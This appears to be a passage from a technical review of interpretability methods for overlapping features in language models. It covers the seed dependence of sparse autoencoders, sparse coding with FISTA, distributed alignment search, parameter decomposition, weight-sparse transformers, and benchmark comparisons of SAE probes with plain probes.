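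Part of the disagreement between runs may be harmless. If activation vectors fill a circle evenly, a dictionary can cover it with three directions 120° apart, and every rotation of the three works equally well. If two runs differ by a 60° rotation, each latent's closest match in the other run has a cosine of only 0.5. None of the three would then count as recurring, even though both runs found the same plane. Gerasimov and others (2026) found that the subspaces spanned by latents recur much more often than the individual latents.

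The disagreement can be greater among the latents that seem to matter most. Delisle and Tan trained several top-k SAEs on each of ten models and ranked the latents by how much the model's loss increased when they set each one to zero. In the five most affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 latents had no match in another run, compared with an expected 19 to 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

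They trace this to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions. Early MLP blocks produce these values, which help attention heads concentrate their weight on a token when no update is needed. In the middle layers, massive activations caused 70% to 99.9% of the activation variance to lie along a single direction.

The top-k rule allows an SAE to rebuild such a direction in several ways. Suppose the large component is (100, 0, 0). One latent along (1, 0, 0) can rebuild it with an activation of 100. Two latents along (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0) can also rebuild it with activations of about 83 each, because their second coordinates cancel. Another run might use (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8), each of which has a cosine of only 0.36 with the directions in the first pair. Removing one latent from either pair leaves a false value of about 67 in a coordinate that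 should be zero. If ordinary features have values around 1, an error this large makes the latent look very important, even though a run with a different seed might not have learned it.

Two tests supported this explanation. In the first, across four models, removing only the part of a top latent outside the dominant direction caused 88% to 100% of the damage. The second used an L1 penalty, which should favour the single latent because the pair needs a total activation of 167 instead of 100. When Delisle and Tan added a small L1 penalty in GPT-2, the share of top-50 latents that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. The reconstruction error outside the dominant direction and the number of active latents changed by less than 1%.

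Massive activations also inflate explained variance, the usual measure of SAE quality. The SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance, but almost all of that was along the one dominant direction. They left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

As a remedy, Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the SAE's output. In the affected models, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 latents then recurred, compared with 4% to 39.5% before. For an existing dictionary, excluding latents with a noticeable component along that direction from the ranking worked about as well. Many published dictionaries already avoid most of the problem because their makers normalised the activations. But even with the direction removed, only 44% to 68% of latents recurred across whole dictionaries, so massive activations explain the strange results at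 the top of the ranking but not seed dependence in general.

### The part that no latent explains

Even outside the dominant direction, Delisle and Tan's standard SAEs left 12% to 33% of the variance unexplained with 64 active latents. Some of this error could be noise, but they cite Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), who found that a linear function of the activations can predict much of an SAE's error. The error therefore has structure and may contain features that the dictionary lacks. In the multiple-choice example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, much of the signal that helped the model recognise the right answer was in the part of the activations that the dictionary left unexplained.

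When an SAE has no latent for a feature, part of that feature can show up in another feature's latent instead of in the remainder. Suppose the layer with A, B and C also stores a feature D along (0, 1), for which the SAE has no latent. When only D is on, latent B has an activation of 0.87 and the decoder produces (−0.43, 0.75). The squared error is 0.25, so the SAE attributes three quarters of the vector's squared length to B, even though B is off. An analyst who sees only the active latents would wrongly report that B is on.

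### Solving for each input afresh

The one-pass encoder is a shortcut. Classical sparse coding keeps the dictionary fixed and, for each input, searches for the activations that minimise

½ ‖h − Σ_i a_i d_i‖² + λ Σ_i |a_i|

FISTA, an algorithm from 2009, does this by repeated correction. It starts with all activations at zero and repeats three steps:

1. Subtract the current reconstruction from h to get the unexplained part.
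2. Increase or decrease each a_i in proportion to the inner product of d_i with the unexplained part.
3. Move every a_i slightly towards zero and, if features cannot be negative, replace negative values with zero.

FISTA also speeds up the search by carrying over some of the previous change at each round. The table shows the version without this carry-over, for the input where A and B are both at 1 and the SAE gave half strengths. The step size is 2/3, and the penalty is small enough to ignore.

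| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |

FISTA's first round does the same kind of calculation as an SAE encoder, and later rounds correct the result. The search doesn't allow negative values. If it did, it could set C to −1 and reconstruct the input with one feature and half the penalty, because A + B equals −C. FISTA takes longer than an SAE encoder, typically 100 to 300 rounds per input.

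If the dictionary is unknown, researchers can learn it by alternating between two steps. They run FISTA with the current dictionary, then hold the activations fixed and adjust the dictionary to reduce the error. Barin-Pacela and colleagues call this DL-FISTA.

### Combinations held out of training

An SAE learns its encoder from the combinations of features in its training data, whereas FISTA uses only the dictionary and the current input. Barin-Pacela and colleagues therefore expected SAEs to do worse on new combinations, and tested this on artificial data with known features. Each input had at most k active features with values between 0 and 1. A random matrix compressed these inputs into fewer dimensions, and the task was to determine whether feature 1 exceeded 0.5. Feature 1 occurred only with features from one half of the list during training and only with those from the other half during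 testing.

With three features in two dimensions, linear probes for features 1 and 3 fitted the training data well but failed on the held-out pair. A probe for feature 2 did badly even on the training data. An SAE trained to predict the true feature values also failed to recover the held-out pair, while sparse coding recovered all three features up to a change of scale.

The larger tests had 50 to 10,000 features. The researchers measured recovery by pairing latents with true features and averaging their correlations, so a score of 1 means perfect recovery up to scale. FISTA with the true dictionary scored at least 0.95 in the comparison of sizes (the minimum is 0.83 in the paper's conclusion) and was right about feature 1 in roughly 97% of the held-out cases. The activations therefore contained enough information to recover the features, even in new combinations.

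Nobody has the true dictionary of a real model, so the results with learned dictionaries matter more. With up to 500 features, DL-FISTA reached an accuracy of 0.92 on held-out combinations, compared with 0.83 for a linear probe. With 10,000 features, its recovery score fell to about 0.3 and the linear probe was more accurate. The SAEs' latents had no consistent advantage over the raw activations at any size.

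More data helped DL-FISTA but not the SAEs. With 100 features in 47 dimensions, DL-FISTA's recovery score rose from about 0.5 with 100 training inputs to 0.98 with 1,000. SAEs with the ReLU and top-k rules levelled off at around 0.35 to 0.45, even with 100,000 inputs.

To find out why the SAEs recovered features poorly, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each SAE's decoder and replaced its encoder with FISTA. This should have improved recovery sharply if the encoder were the main problem, but the scores mostly stayed between 0.15 and 0.4. DL-FISTA, which learned its own dictionary, scored 0.75 to 0.95. Starting FISTA from the SAE's activations made no difference after 100 rounds, and changing the strength of the penalty helped only modestly. The SAEs' directions were wrong, so even an exact search would find the wrong features. With 5,000 features, the learned directions had an average cosine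 of only about 0.2 to 0.35 with the true ones, for both the SAEs and DL-FISTA.

The top-k SAE with 100 features is an exception to the conclusion that the dictionary is the bottleneck. Its directions had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true ones, but only 49% of the latents it activated were correct. FISTA with the same decoder reached a recovery score of 0.87, so the encoder seems to have been the weaker part.

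The failure with many features may also depend on the amount of data. The tests of different sizes used 5,000 training inputs with ten active features each. With 10,000 features, each would appear only about five times, which is very little data for learning its direction. The experiment with more data had 100 features, so it doesn't show whether more data would help with larger numbers of features.

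### Sparse coding on Pythia and Gemma

The same researchers also tried DL-FISTA on real activations, with 2,048 latents for Pythia-70M and 16,384 for Gemma-2-2B. They trained a simple classifier on the latents for each of eight text classification tasks, such as identifying the topic of a news article. The table shows the average accuracy in per cent.

| Input to the classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
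|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 92.21 | 95.62 |
| SAE latents | 92.21 | 94.63 |
| DL-FISTA latents | 92.38 | 95.79 |

On Gemma, DL-FISTA outperformed the top-k SAE on all eight tasks and the raw activations on six. Its average lead over the raw activations is only 0.17 percentage points in both models, and on Pythia that is about the size of the reported uncertainty in the raw-activation score. Its 1.2-point lead over the SAE on Gemma is more convincing. All eight tasks used test data of the same kind as the training data, so they don't show whether DL-FISTA handles new combinations of features better in a real model. The results do show that per-input sparse coding is practical with 16,384 latents, about 1/2,000 the size of the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet.

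## What other methods try to read or avoid overlapping codes?

A sparse dictionary has to find every feature in a layer without a hypothesis about what those features are. An analyst with a specific hypothesis can instead search for one subspace that behaves as the hypothesis predicts. Other researchers split the model's weights instead of its activations, train models whose parts overlap less, or train a second language model to describe activations in words.

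### Swapping a subspace between two inputs

Distributed alignment search (DAS) starts from a hypothesis about how a model solves a task, written as a small program with intermediate variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced it as a way to find the subspace that plays the part of one such variable. Each test has three steps:

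1. Run the model on two inputs, called the base and the source, and record the activation vector of the chosen layer in both runs.
2. Rotate both vectors, copy k coordinates from the source to the base, and rotate the result back.
3. Continue the base run from the changed vector. Compare its output with what the program returns when the matching variable is copied from the source.

If P is the projection onto the k chosen directions, the changed vector is

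ĥ = h_base + P(h_source − h_base)

Gradient descent adjusts the rotation, but not the model's weights, to make the model's outputs match the program's as often as possible. The score is the share of swaps that produce the predicted output.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a tiny network that computes "x₁ and x₂" for inputs of 0 or 1. Both of its neurons mix the two inputs:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

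h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Copying x₁ from the source should change the output from false to true.

| Activation vector | h₁ | h₂ | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | false |
| Source | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | true |
| Base with neuron 1 copied | 0.60 | 0.94 | 1.54 | false |
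| Base with the first rotated coordinate copied | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | true |

An analyst who copied single neurons would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't represent x₁ separately. After a rotation by 20°, the two coordinates are exactly x₁ and x₂, and every swap works.

The two directions in this network are perpendicular, so there is no superposition. Overlap is harder for DAS because a rotation keeps its coordinates perpendicular. In the earlier example, "cat" is at (1, 0) and "happy" is at (0.6, 0.8). If the base input has only "happy" and the source input has only "cat", the swap should give both features a strength of 1. Swapping along the "cat" direction gives (1, 0.8), which has "happy" at 1 but "cat" at only 0.4. Swapping along the exact "cat" probe vector gives (1.24, 0.32), which has "cat" at 1 but "happy" at only 0.4. No other single direction gives both features a strength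 of 1.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a version of DAS that replaces the rotation with any learnable invertible function. Such a function could separate "cat" and "happy", but it could not give each of three features its own dimension in a two-dimensional space.

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on small networks that compare two pairs of objects. The right answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, so AABB and ABCD are true and ABCC is false. They hypothesized that the network first decides whether each pair matches. With DAS, up to 100% of the swaps in the first layer gave the predicted output. A brute-force search for the best assignment of whole neurons reached 60%, and the neuron-aligned version closest to the learned rotation reached 73%. Chance is about 50%. These results are the best of three runs and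 were scored on the same data that the search used, so they may be somewhat inflated.

A subspace can get a perfect score even if it represents a different variable from the one being tested. In a second experiment, a version of BERT judged whether one sentence implies another that differs in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace in layer 9 that seemed to represent whether the first word implies the second, and every swap worked. But a second search split that subspace almost perfectly into parts that represent the identities of the two words. Swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, so the first test couldn't show whether the subspace represented the relation or the words. In the networks that compared pairs, the "match" subspace didn't split into the identities of the objects.

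The search can also succeed because it has so many subspaces to choose from. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks that performed at chance. DAS failed in small networks, but its score rose when the hidden layer was much larger than the 16-dimensional input. They present the experiment as a check that DAS cannot build new behaviour out of random structure. The result is also a reason to run the same search on an untrained network of the same size before trusting a high score.

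Later versions reduced the computation needed for the search. *RAVEL* (2024) learns only the k directions needed instead of the full rotation, and *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), a study of the language model Alpaca, learns k through adjustable masks. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) also uses masks to choose the size of the subspace.

### Swaps that open an unused pathway

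A swap can change the output as predicted by activating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

Only the third unit carries x to the output. The first varies with x but has no connection to the output, and the second has a connection but is always zero. Swapping along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), which combines the first two units, from a source with x = 3 into a base with x = 1 changes the hidden vector from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes 2 + 1 = 3. The swap looks like a complete success, although it left the third unit unchanged. The difference between the two inputs in the first unit pushed the second unit to a value it never has in normal use.

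MLP blocks have many dimensions in which this can happen. In GPT-2 Small, a block's 3,072 neurons write to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of neuron space are disconnected from the output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the signal that encodes which name came first in sentences like the one about Mary and John, where the right answer is "Mary". They searched for one direction in the MLP block of layer 8, which earlier work had found to matter little for this task, and one in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A value above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

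| What the swap replaced | Reduction in preference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Swapping one direction in the MLP had a large effect, while swapping the entire MLP activation had almost none and even helped slightly. Most of the effect also disappeared after removing the disconnected part of the direction, which can't influence anything by itself. This is strong evidence that the swap created a signal instead of finding one. However, Makelov and colleagues accept the direction in the residual stream as faithful, supported by further experiments on the mechanism, and consider swaps there less prone to the problem.

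One reply to this objection, at least for the toy network, is that its first two units can be described as carrying x along two directions whose effects normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that a rotation of the hidden layer makes the "illusory" direction the faithful one, so the distinction is artificial in that example. In GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix the activations of different components, such as an MLP block and the residual stream. They also expect DAS to find illusory directions in nearly every MLP block between two components that exchange a signal, and think it implausible that all those blocks contain perfectly cancelling copies. Their argument seems convincing for the MLP direction, but it doesn't discredit DAS in general, since an analyst can repeat each swap without the disconnected part and compare the result with a swap of the whole component.

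### Splitting the weights

DAS needs a hypothesis and a site to search. Parameter decomposition, which splits the trained weights into sparsely used pieces, needs neither. The most developed version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), is the method that Bushnaq and colleagues used to find attention pieces that span several heads. It writes each weight matrix as

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Piece c reads the activation along v_c and writes the result along u_c. Δ is the part of the matrix that the pieces leave out. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, so the pieces can read and write along overlapping directions.

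For each token, a second network assigns every piece an importance g_c between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies each piece by a number m_c between g_c and 1, and the model's output should stay nearly the same for any choice of these numbers. This is much stricter than removing all unimportant pieces at once. Suppose a weight of 1 has been split into 1, 5 and −5. Removing the last two together changes nothing, but removing only the −5 leaves 6. The method must therefore treat both as important or find a better split.

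Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

L = β₁L_adversarial + β₂L_random + β₃L_importance + β₄L_frequency + β₅L_Δ

The first two measure how much the output changes when the numbers m_c are chosen to do the most damage and when they are random. The third keeps the number of important pieces low, and the fifth keeps Δ small. The fourth discourages merging two unrelated mechanisms into one piece, because the penalty for a piece grows slightly faster than its use. A piece that is fully important on 200 tokens adds 200 × log₂ 201 ≈ 1,530 to the penalty before averaging, while two pieces that are each fully important on 100 tokens add 1,332 together. Weight pieces can still be polysemantic. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of such merging in some of their decompositions, where one piece did two unrelated jobs depending on the sign of its input.

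An early version of the method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, appeared in early 2025. It recovered known mechanisms in toy models, including some that used features in superposition, but it required a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) reduced both problems in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* and moved to slightly larger models. Later that year, Christensen and Smith (2025) recovered the expected two-step circuit in a toy model of induction in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, and found pieces of GPT-2 Small for concepts such as "golf" and "basketball".

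VPD then decomposed all 24 weight matrices of the four-layer, 67-million-parameter model, not counting those that convert tokens to vectors and back. Of 38,912 available pieces, about 10,000 were in use, and an average of 205 were important at each token. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half to four times as many available pieces, the number in use, counted differently this time, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders trained on the same model, the number of latents in use grew with the size of the dictionary. VPD's stable count suggests that it avoids the splitting seen in sparse dictionaries.

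The attention pieces also show that a single head's map can miss behavior shared across heads. One query piece and one key piece in layer 1 together produce attention to recent tokens. Removing their interaction from the scores eliminated this attention in every head that showed a moderate or large amount of it, not just in the head an analyst would label the "previous token" head from its map.

The decomposition is far from exact. With only the important pieces switched on, the loss rises from the original model's 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model reached after 12% of its training. A more serious problem is that the method requires the pieces to be removable in any combination, and they are not. An adversary that searched for damaging choices of m_c for 20 steps changed the output moderately, with a KL divergence (a measure of how far two sets of predictions differ) of 0.83. After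 320 steps, the divergence was 40. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring perfect robustness would be too strict, because an adversary can add up tiny amounts of noise from weights that hardly matter. But they don't know how much robustness is enough for explanations of single inputs to combine into an explanation of the whole model.

Bushnaq and colleagues also tried to edit the model by changing the output of one piece that is important for emoticons. The edit made the model predict "o" after the start of an emoticon. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the same change with fewer side effects. With only ten examples, fine-tuning still disturbed nearby text less than the edit did, but it disturbed other text more. They chose this task because the model seemed to have few pieces for it, which should have made it a favourable case for the edit.

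Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, reached larger models by decomposing each matrix locally. Their method, ASPD, trains a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream and pairs each latent with one weight piece. The latent's activation determines whether its piece is on, and training minimises

‖Wx − Σ_c g_c (v_c · x) u_c‖² + λ‖r − r̂‖²

where x is the input to the matrix, g_c is 1 if latent c is active and 0 otherwise, r is the residual stream vector and r̂ is its reconstruction. An average of 32 pieces are active per token. Since the target is the output of the matrix itself, the training signal doesn't have to pass through all the later layers.

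Cao and colleagues decomposed one matrix from each of GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B into pieces. In Qwen, removing the pieces most closely tied to a chosen feature affected that feature 6.7 times as selectively as removing random pieces. The same edit with VPD pieces was no better than random. They also decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 Small into 442,368 pieces and traced part of the circuit for the Mary-and-John task. Pieces that detect a repeated name feed an attention head that helps suppress that name. Removing one pair of query and key pieces from this head greatly reduced its attention to the repeated name.

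Some of this progress comes from dropping the requirements that made parameter decomposition distinctive. ASPD doesn't require its pieces to add up to the original weights or to be removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues tested these requirements and left them out because they had mixed or negative effects on ASPD's scores. But those scores measure whether pieces are interpretable, distinct and useful for edits, not whether every combination of unused pieces can be removed. Cao and colleagues also show that a transcoder is a special case of their formulation, and on the Qwen matrix a transcoder's pieces were about as interpretable as ASPD's. Because ASPD uses a sparse autoencoder to select which pieces are on, it may also have problems such as splitting and absorption.

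Interference weights, the accidental connections that overlap creates between features, raise a more basic doubt. Shi and colleagues describe a toy model from Anthropic in which intended and accidental connections have similar sizes, so no size cutoff can separate them. Parameter decomposition might separate them, but Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has tested this on a model where the accidental connections are known.

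### Training models with few connections

Researchers who can train a model from scratch may be able to avoid much of the overlap. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, November 2025) describes transformers in which most weights are exactly zero. Each neuron can read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many channels.

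The OpenAI researchers trained GPT-2-style models on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They also allowed only one in four activations to be nonzero. Because the number of nonzero weights is set separately from the width, a model can become wider without gaining connections.

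To measure how easy the models are to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still do it. The procedure learns which neurons and channels to keep by balancing the task's error against the circuit's size, measured as the number of nonzero weights between the parts it keeps. It freezes everything else at its average activation. At the same task error, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with equal overall prediction error.

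The circuit for closing strings has only nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP block detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value, so it finds the opening mark and copies its type. These two neurons and the key and value channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, including the nine in the circuit. Gao and colleagues therefore hope analysts could one day find such circuits without choosing a task first. Some but not all of the parts had the same meaning throughout the training data.

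A circuit for nested lists allowed a better test, because it predicted a mistake. The model has to choose between "]" and "]]". One attention head detects open brackets and averages this signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. The average should shrink as a list gets longer: two open brackets give 0.2 among 10 tokens but 0.04 among 50. The complete model, not just the pruned circuit, did fail on longer lists, and a successful prediction about new inputs is much stronger evidence than a diagram.

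With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero makes a model easier to interpret but worsens its predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a limit repeated in the abstract of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* for ICML 2026. They describe such models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. To try to get around this, they trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of an existing ordinary model, but the results are preliminary.

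The small circuits may also misrepresent the models they come from. A 2026 replication on models trained on simple stories confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, then tested whether those circuits do what the full model does. In one task, the model had to choose "he" or "she" to match a name. The researcher replaced the right answers with nonsense, using "is" for male names and "when" for female names. Pruning still found a circuit with over 95% accuracy, though it had about 30 parts, compared with about ten for the real task. There was no reason for the full model to contain a circuit for the nonsense task, so pruning must have created one by choosing which parts to remove.

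Other pruned circuits solved a real task, but differently from the full model. In one, an attention head that focuses on the name in the full model spread its attention evenly. Another test required choosing a pronoun for the first of two people, and the examples used for pruning always paired a man with a woman. A circuit could therefore succeed by looking at the second name and choosing the pronoun for the opposite gender. Many of the pruned circuits apparently did this, since they failed completely when both people had the same gender, while the full model was right in 81% of those cases.

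These results are stronger evidence against the pruning procedure than against sparse training. The replication also replaced removed parts with zero instead of their average, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. Gao and colleagues had shown that removing a circuit's parts from the full model severely harms performance on the task, and the mistake on long lists is hard to explain unless their account of that circuit is right. But the factor of 16 depends on pruning, and it is uncertain how large the difference would be if only faithful circuits counted.

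### Describing an activation in words

Researchers can also train a language model to read another model's activations and explain them in ordinary language. Cao and colleagues mention one example, the "activation oracles" that Karvonen and others introduced in 2025 as general-purpose explainers. Because a language model is a highly nonlinear decoder, it could in principle recover overlapping features that no weighted sum of the activations can. Analysts can also ask about different properties without training a separate classifier for each.

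The same flexibility makes the answers hard to interpret. Suppose an activation vector contains the information that a text mentions the Eiffel Tower, but nothing about Paris. A decoder asked for the city could answer "Paris" from its own knowledge. That answer would be correct about the text but wrong about what the model under study had represented. Testing the decoder on texts with known answers wouldn't reveal this error, because the decoder's answer would match the known one. A better test would use facts that the decoder can't know or infer, such as invented ones taught only to the model under study.

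A language model also can't restore information that overlap has destroyed. In the three-feature layout, the zero vector can mean that all three features are present or that none are. Given that vector, the model would still produce a fluent answer, which would at best reflect whichever case was more common in its training.

Even a correct description shows only that the activation contains the information, as a high probe score does. To test whether the model uses that information, an analyst would have to change the activation so that the description changes, for example from "the speaker is lying" to "the speaker is honest", and check whether the original model's behaviour changes to match. As with subspace swaps, though, the change might work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

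## Do the recovered features do better than neurons and plain probes?

A method that recovers overlapping features should outperform simpler tools on some test. The most direct test would compare its features with the ones the model uses, but nobody knows what those are in a trained language model. Researchers instead test methods on artificial data with known features, properties that people have labelled, and tasks where they can predict the effect of an intervention. A method can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

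### Which test supports which claim

Shi and colleagues' six levels of claims about a feature help sort the results. The table pairs each level with a test that can support it.

| Level | Claim | Supporting test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The activations contain information about the feature | A probe predicts it better than a guess that ignores the activations |
| 2 | A given type of decoder can recover its value | The decoder's error on new examples stays below a stated limit |
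| 3 | The method has found its direction | The direction matches a known one, as in artificial data |
| 4 | The reconstruction can stand in for the activations | The model behaves the same when it runs on the reconstruction |
| 5 | The model uses the feature as claimed | Removing or swapping it changes the output through the claimed pathway |
| 6 | The account explains the computation | It predicts the results of new interventions |

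Passing one level doesn't guarantee passing the levels below it. A dictionary might reconstruct activations well enough to replace them (level 4) even though its directions are not the model's (level 3).

One of the most common scores for sparse autoencoders doesn't fit on this scale. A language model describes a latent, and a second one uses the description to predict which texts activate the latent. A high score means the description fits the latent. But the latent belongs to the autoencoder, so a high score is little evidence that the model being studied has a matching feature.

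Board games allow a more direct test, because a transformer that predicts moves has to keep track of the board and researchers know the position at every move. Shi and colleagues review a 2024 study in which Karvonen and others trained dictionaries on the activations of small chess and Othello transformers. When the researchers used one latent at a time to detect each property of the board, the best chess dictionaries scored 0.48 out of 1, compared with 0.98 for linear probes. When they combined all the latents that had been highly precise on training games, the dictionaries rebuilt the board with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.98 again for the probes. Dictionaries for a transformer with random weights scored only 0.11 on the first test and 0.01 on the second. The dictionaries for the trained transformers had therefore captured real information about the board, but less than the probes,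 which had the advantage of labels for every property.

The same study shows that a score can mislead. In the first layer, where probes found little information about the board, the dictionaries still appeared to reconstruct it, scoring 0.52. Nearly all of that score came from pieces that hadn't moved from their starting squares. Excluding those squares lowered it to 0.01.

### Probes on 113 datasets

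Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE latents with plain probes on language models. They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence follows from another, or whether an athlete plays basketball. For each text, they recorded the activations of Gemma 2 9B at the last token, and they repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B. Their SAE probe has three steps:

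1. Pass the activations through a published sparse autoencoder.
2. Keep the k latents whose average activation differs most between the two classes, with k set to 16 or 128.
3. Train a logistic regression on those latents.

The competition consisted of five classifiers on the raw activations, from logistic regression to a small neural network.

Trying many autoencoders on each dataset and reporting the best test score makes them look better than they are. Kantamneni and colleagues instead picked the method with the highest AUROC on each dataset's validation data, then measured its AUROC on the test data. They did this once with only the five ordinary classifiers to choose from and once with SAE probes added.

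With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Adding an option can lower the test score because a method sometimes scores best on validation data by luck.

Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAE probes to be more useful when labels are scarce or unreliable, since using a few meaningful latents should leave less room for overfitting. They reduced the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half the labels. SAE probes did not help on average under any of these conditions. They also tested eight datasets where the new texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language or mentioning cartoon characters instead of historical figures. Logistic regression on the raw activations usually performed better than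 SAE probes on these datasets.

Irrelevant latents explain some of the failures on new kinds of text. For a probe that detects the phrase "living room", the eight selected latents included one for mentions of living rooms, but also one for materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the latent that a language model ranked most relevant raised the AUROC on the new texts by 0.024, and by 0.052 on a second task. An analyst can make this repair because latents have descriptions, but the need for it shows that the automatic selection had picked up accidental patterns.

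These results are less surprising given that an SAE computes its latents from the activations alone, so the latents contain no information that the raw activations lack. A plain probe's weights are fitted directly to the task, while an SAE probe has to combine latents whose weights were learned for reconstruction. The comparison therefore tests whether the autoencoder's weights suit the concepts people care about better than weights fitted from scratch. On average they don't, even when training data is scarce.

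Sparse autoencoders look better when the probe may read only a few units. In such tests on SAEBench, a benchmark by Karvonen and others (2025), latents beat neurons, principal components and single coordinates of the residual stream. In *Shaped SAEs*, Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) improved on earlier designs in these tests by learning a linear transformation of the activations together with the dictionary. But they describe their gains on the 113 datasets as marginal, so their claim that improved SAEs have addressed the objections of Kantamneni and colleagues seems too strong. Limiting the number of units also puts raw activations at a disadvantage, because the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary, and someone who only wants an accurate detector has no reason to accept the limit.

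A better defence is that SAEs are for finding concepts nobody has thought to look for. Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues attribute this defence to Peng and others (2026). The 113 datasets can't test it, because each starts from a concept somebody has already named and labelled.

### Edits with a predicted result

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tests whether features can control a model's behaviour. An analyst specifies a variable that the model supposedly uses for a task, and each method must find the part of a hidden vector that plays the variable's role. The evaluation replaces that part with its value from a second input and checks whether the output changes as it should if the part plays that role. The tasks are the sentences about Mary and John, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, questions about the colour of an object,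 and school science questions. The four models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. Mueller and colleagues fix the pairs of inputs in advance and keep one test set private so nobody can tune a method to it.

Distributed alignment search, which learns a subspace from examples of the desired effect, did best. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than what Mueller and colleagues call neurons. They use the word for single coordinates of the hidden vector, not units inside an MLP block, so the result is worse for sparse autoencoders than it sounds.

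Like the probes, the winning method had an advantage because it used examples made for the task. Its lead also doesn't prove that the model normally uses every subspace it found, since a swap can work through a pathway the model doesn't otherwise use. Still, someone who knows which variable to look for currently has little reason to start from an SAE. Shi and colleagues cite similar results from Wu and others (2025), who found that dictionaries weren't competitive with prompting, fine-tuning and simple supervised directions for detecting concepts and steering models.

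### High scores from partly random dictionaries

All these comparisons are between dictionaries and other methods. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) instead examines whether the dictionaries had learned the right directions.

They began with artificial data, where the true features are known. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions to serve as features and built each activation vector from about 20 of them. They then tested whether four types of SAE could recover these features. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, which matched the data more precisely than anyone could manage with a real model. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

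When all features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. One of them, BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents per batch instead of per input, found 3 of the 3,200 directions. The fourth, the plain top-k autoencoder, found 99.9%. The data therefore contained enough information to recover the directions, and the other three designs failed because of how they learn.

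In a second version, the most common features were active on about one input in 16 and the rarest on about one in 300,000. This is closer to real text, where a few features are common and most are rare. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered 7% to 9% of the features and top-k recovered 43%, almost entirely the most common ones. The uneven frequencies explain much of the gap between variance explained and features recovered. The most common 8% of features account for roughly 55% of all the times any feature is active, so a dictionary can score fairly well on reconstruction while missing nearly all the others.

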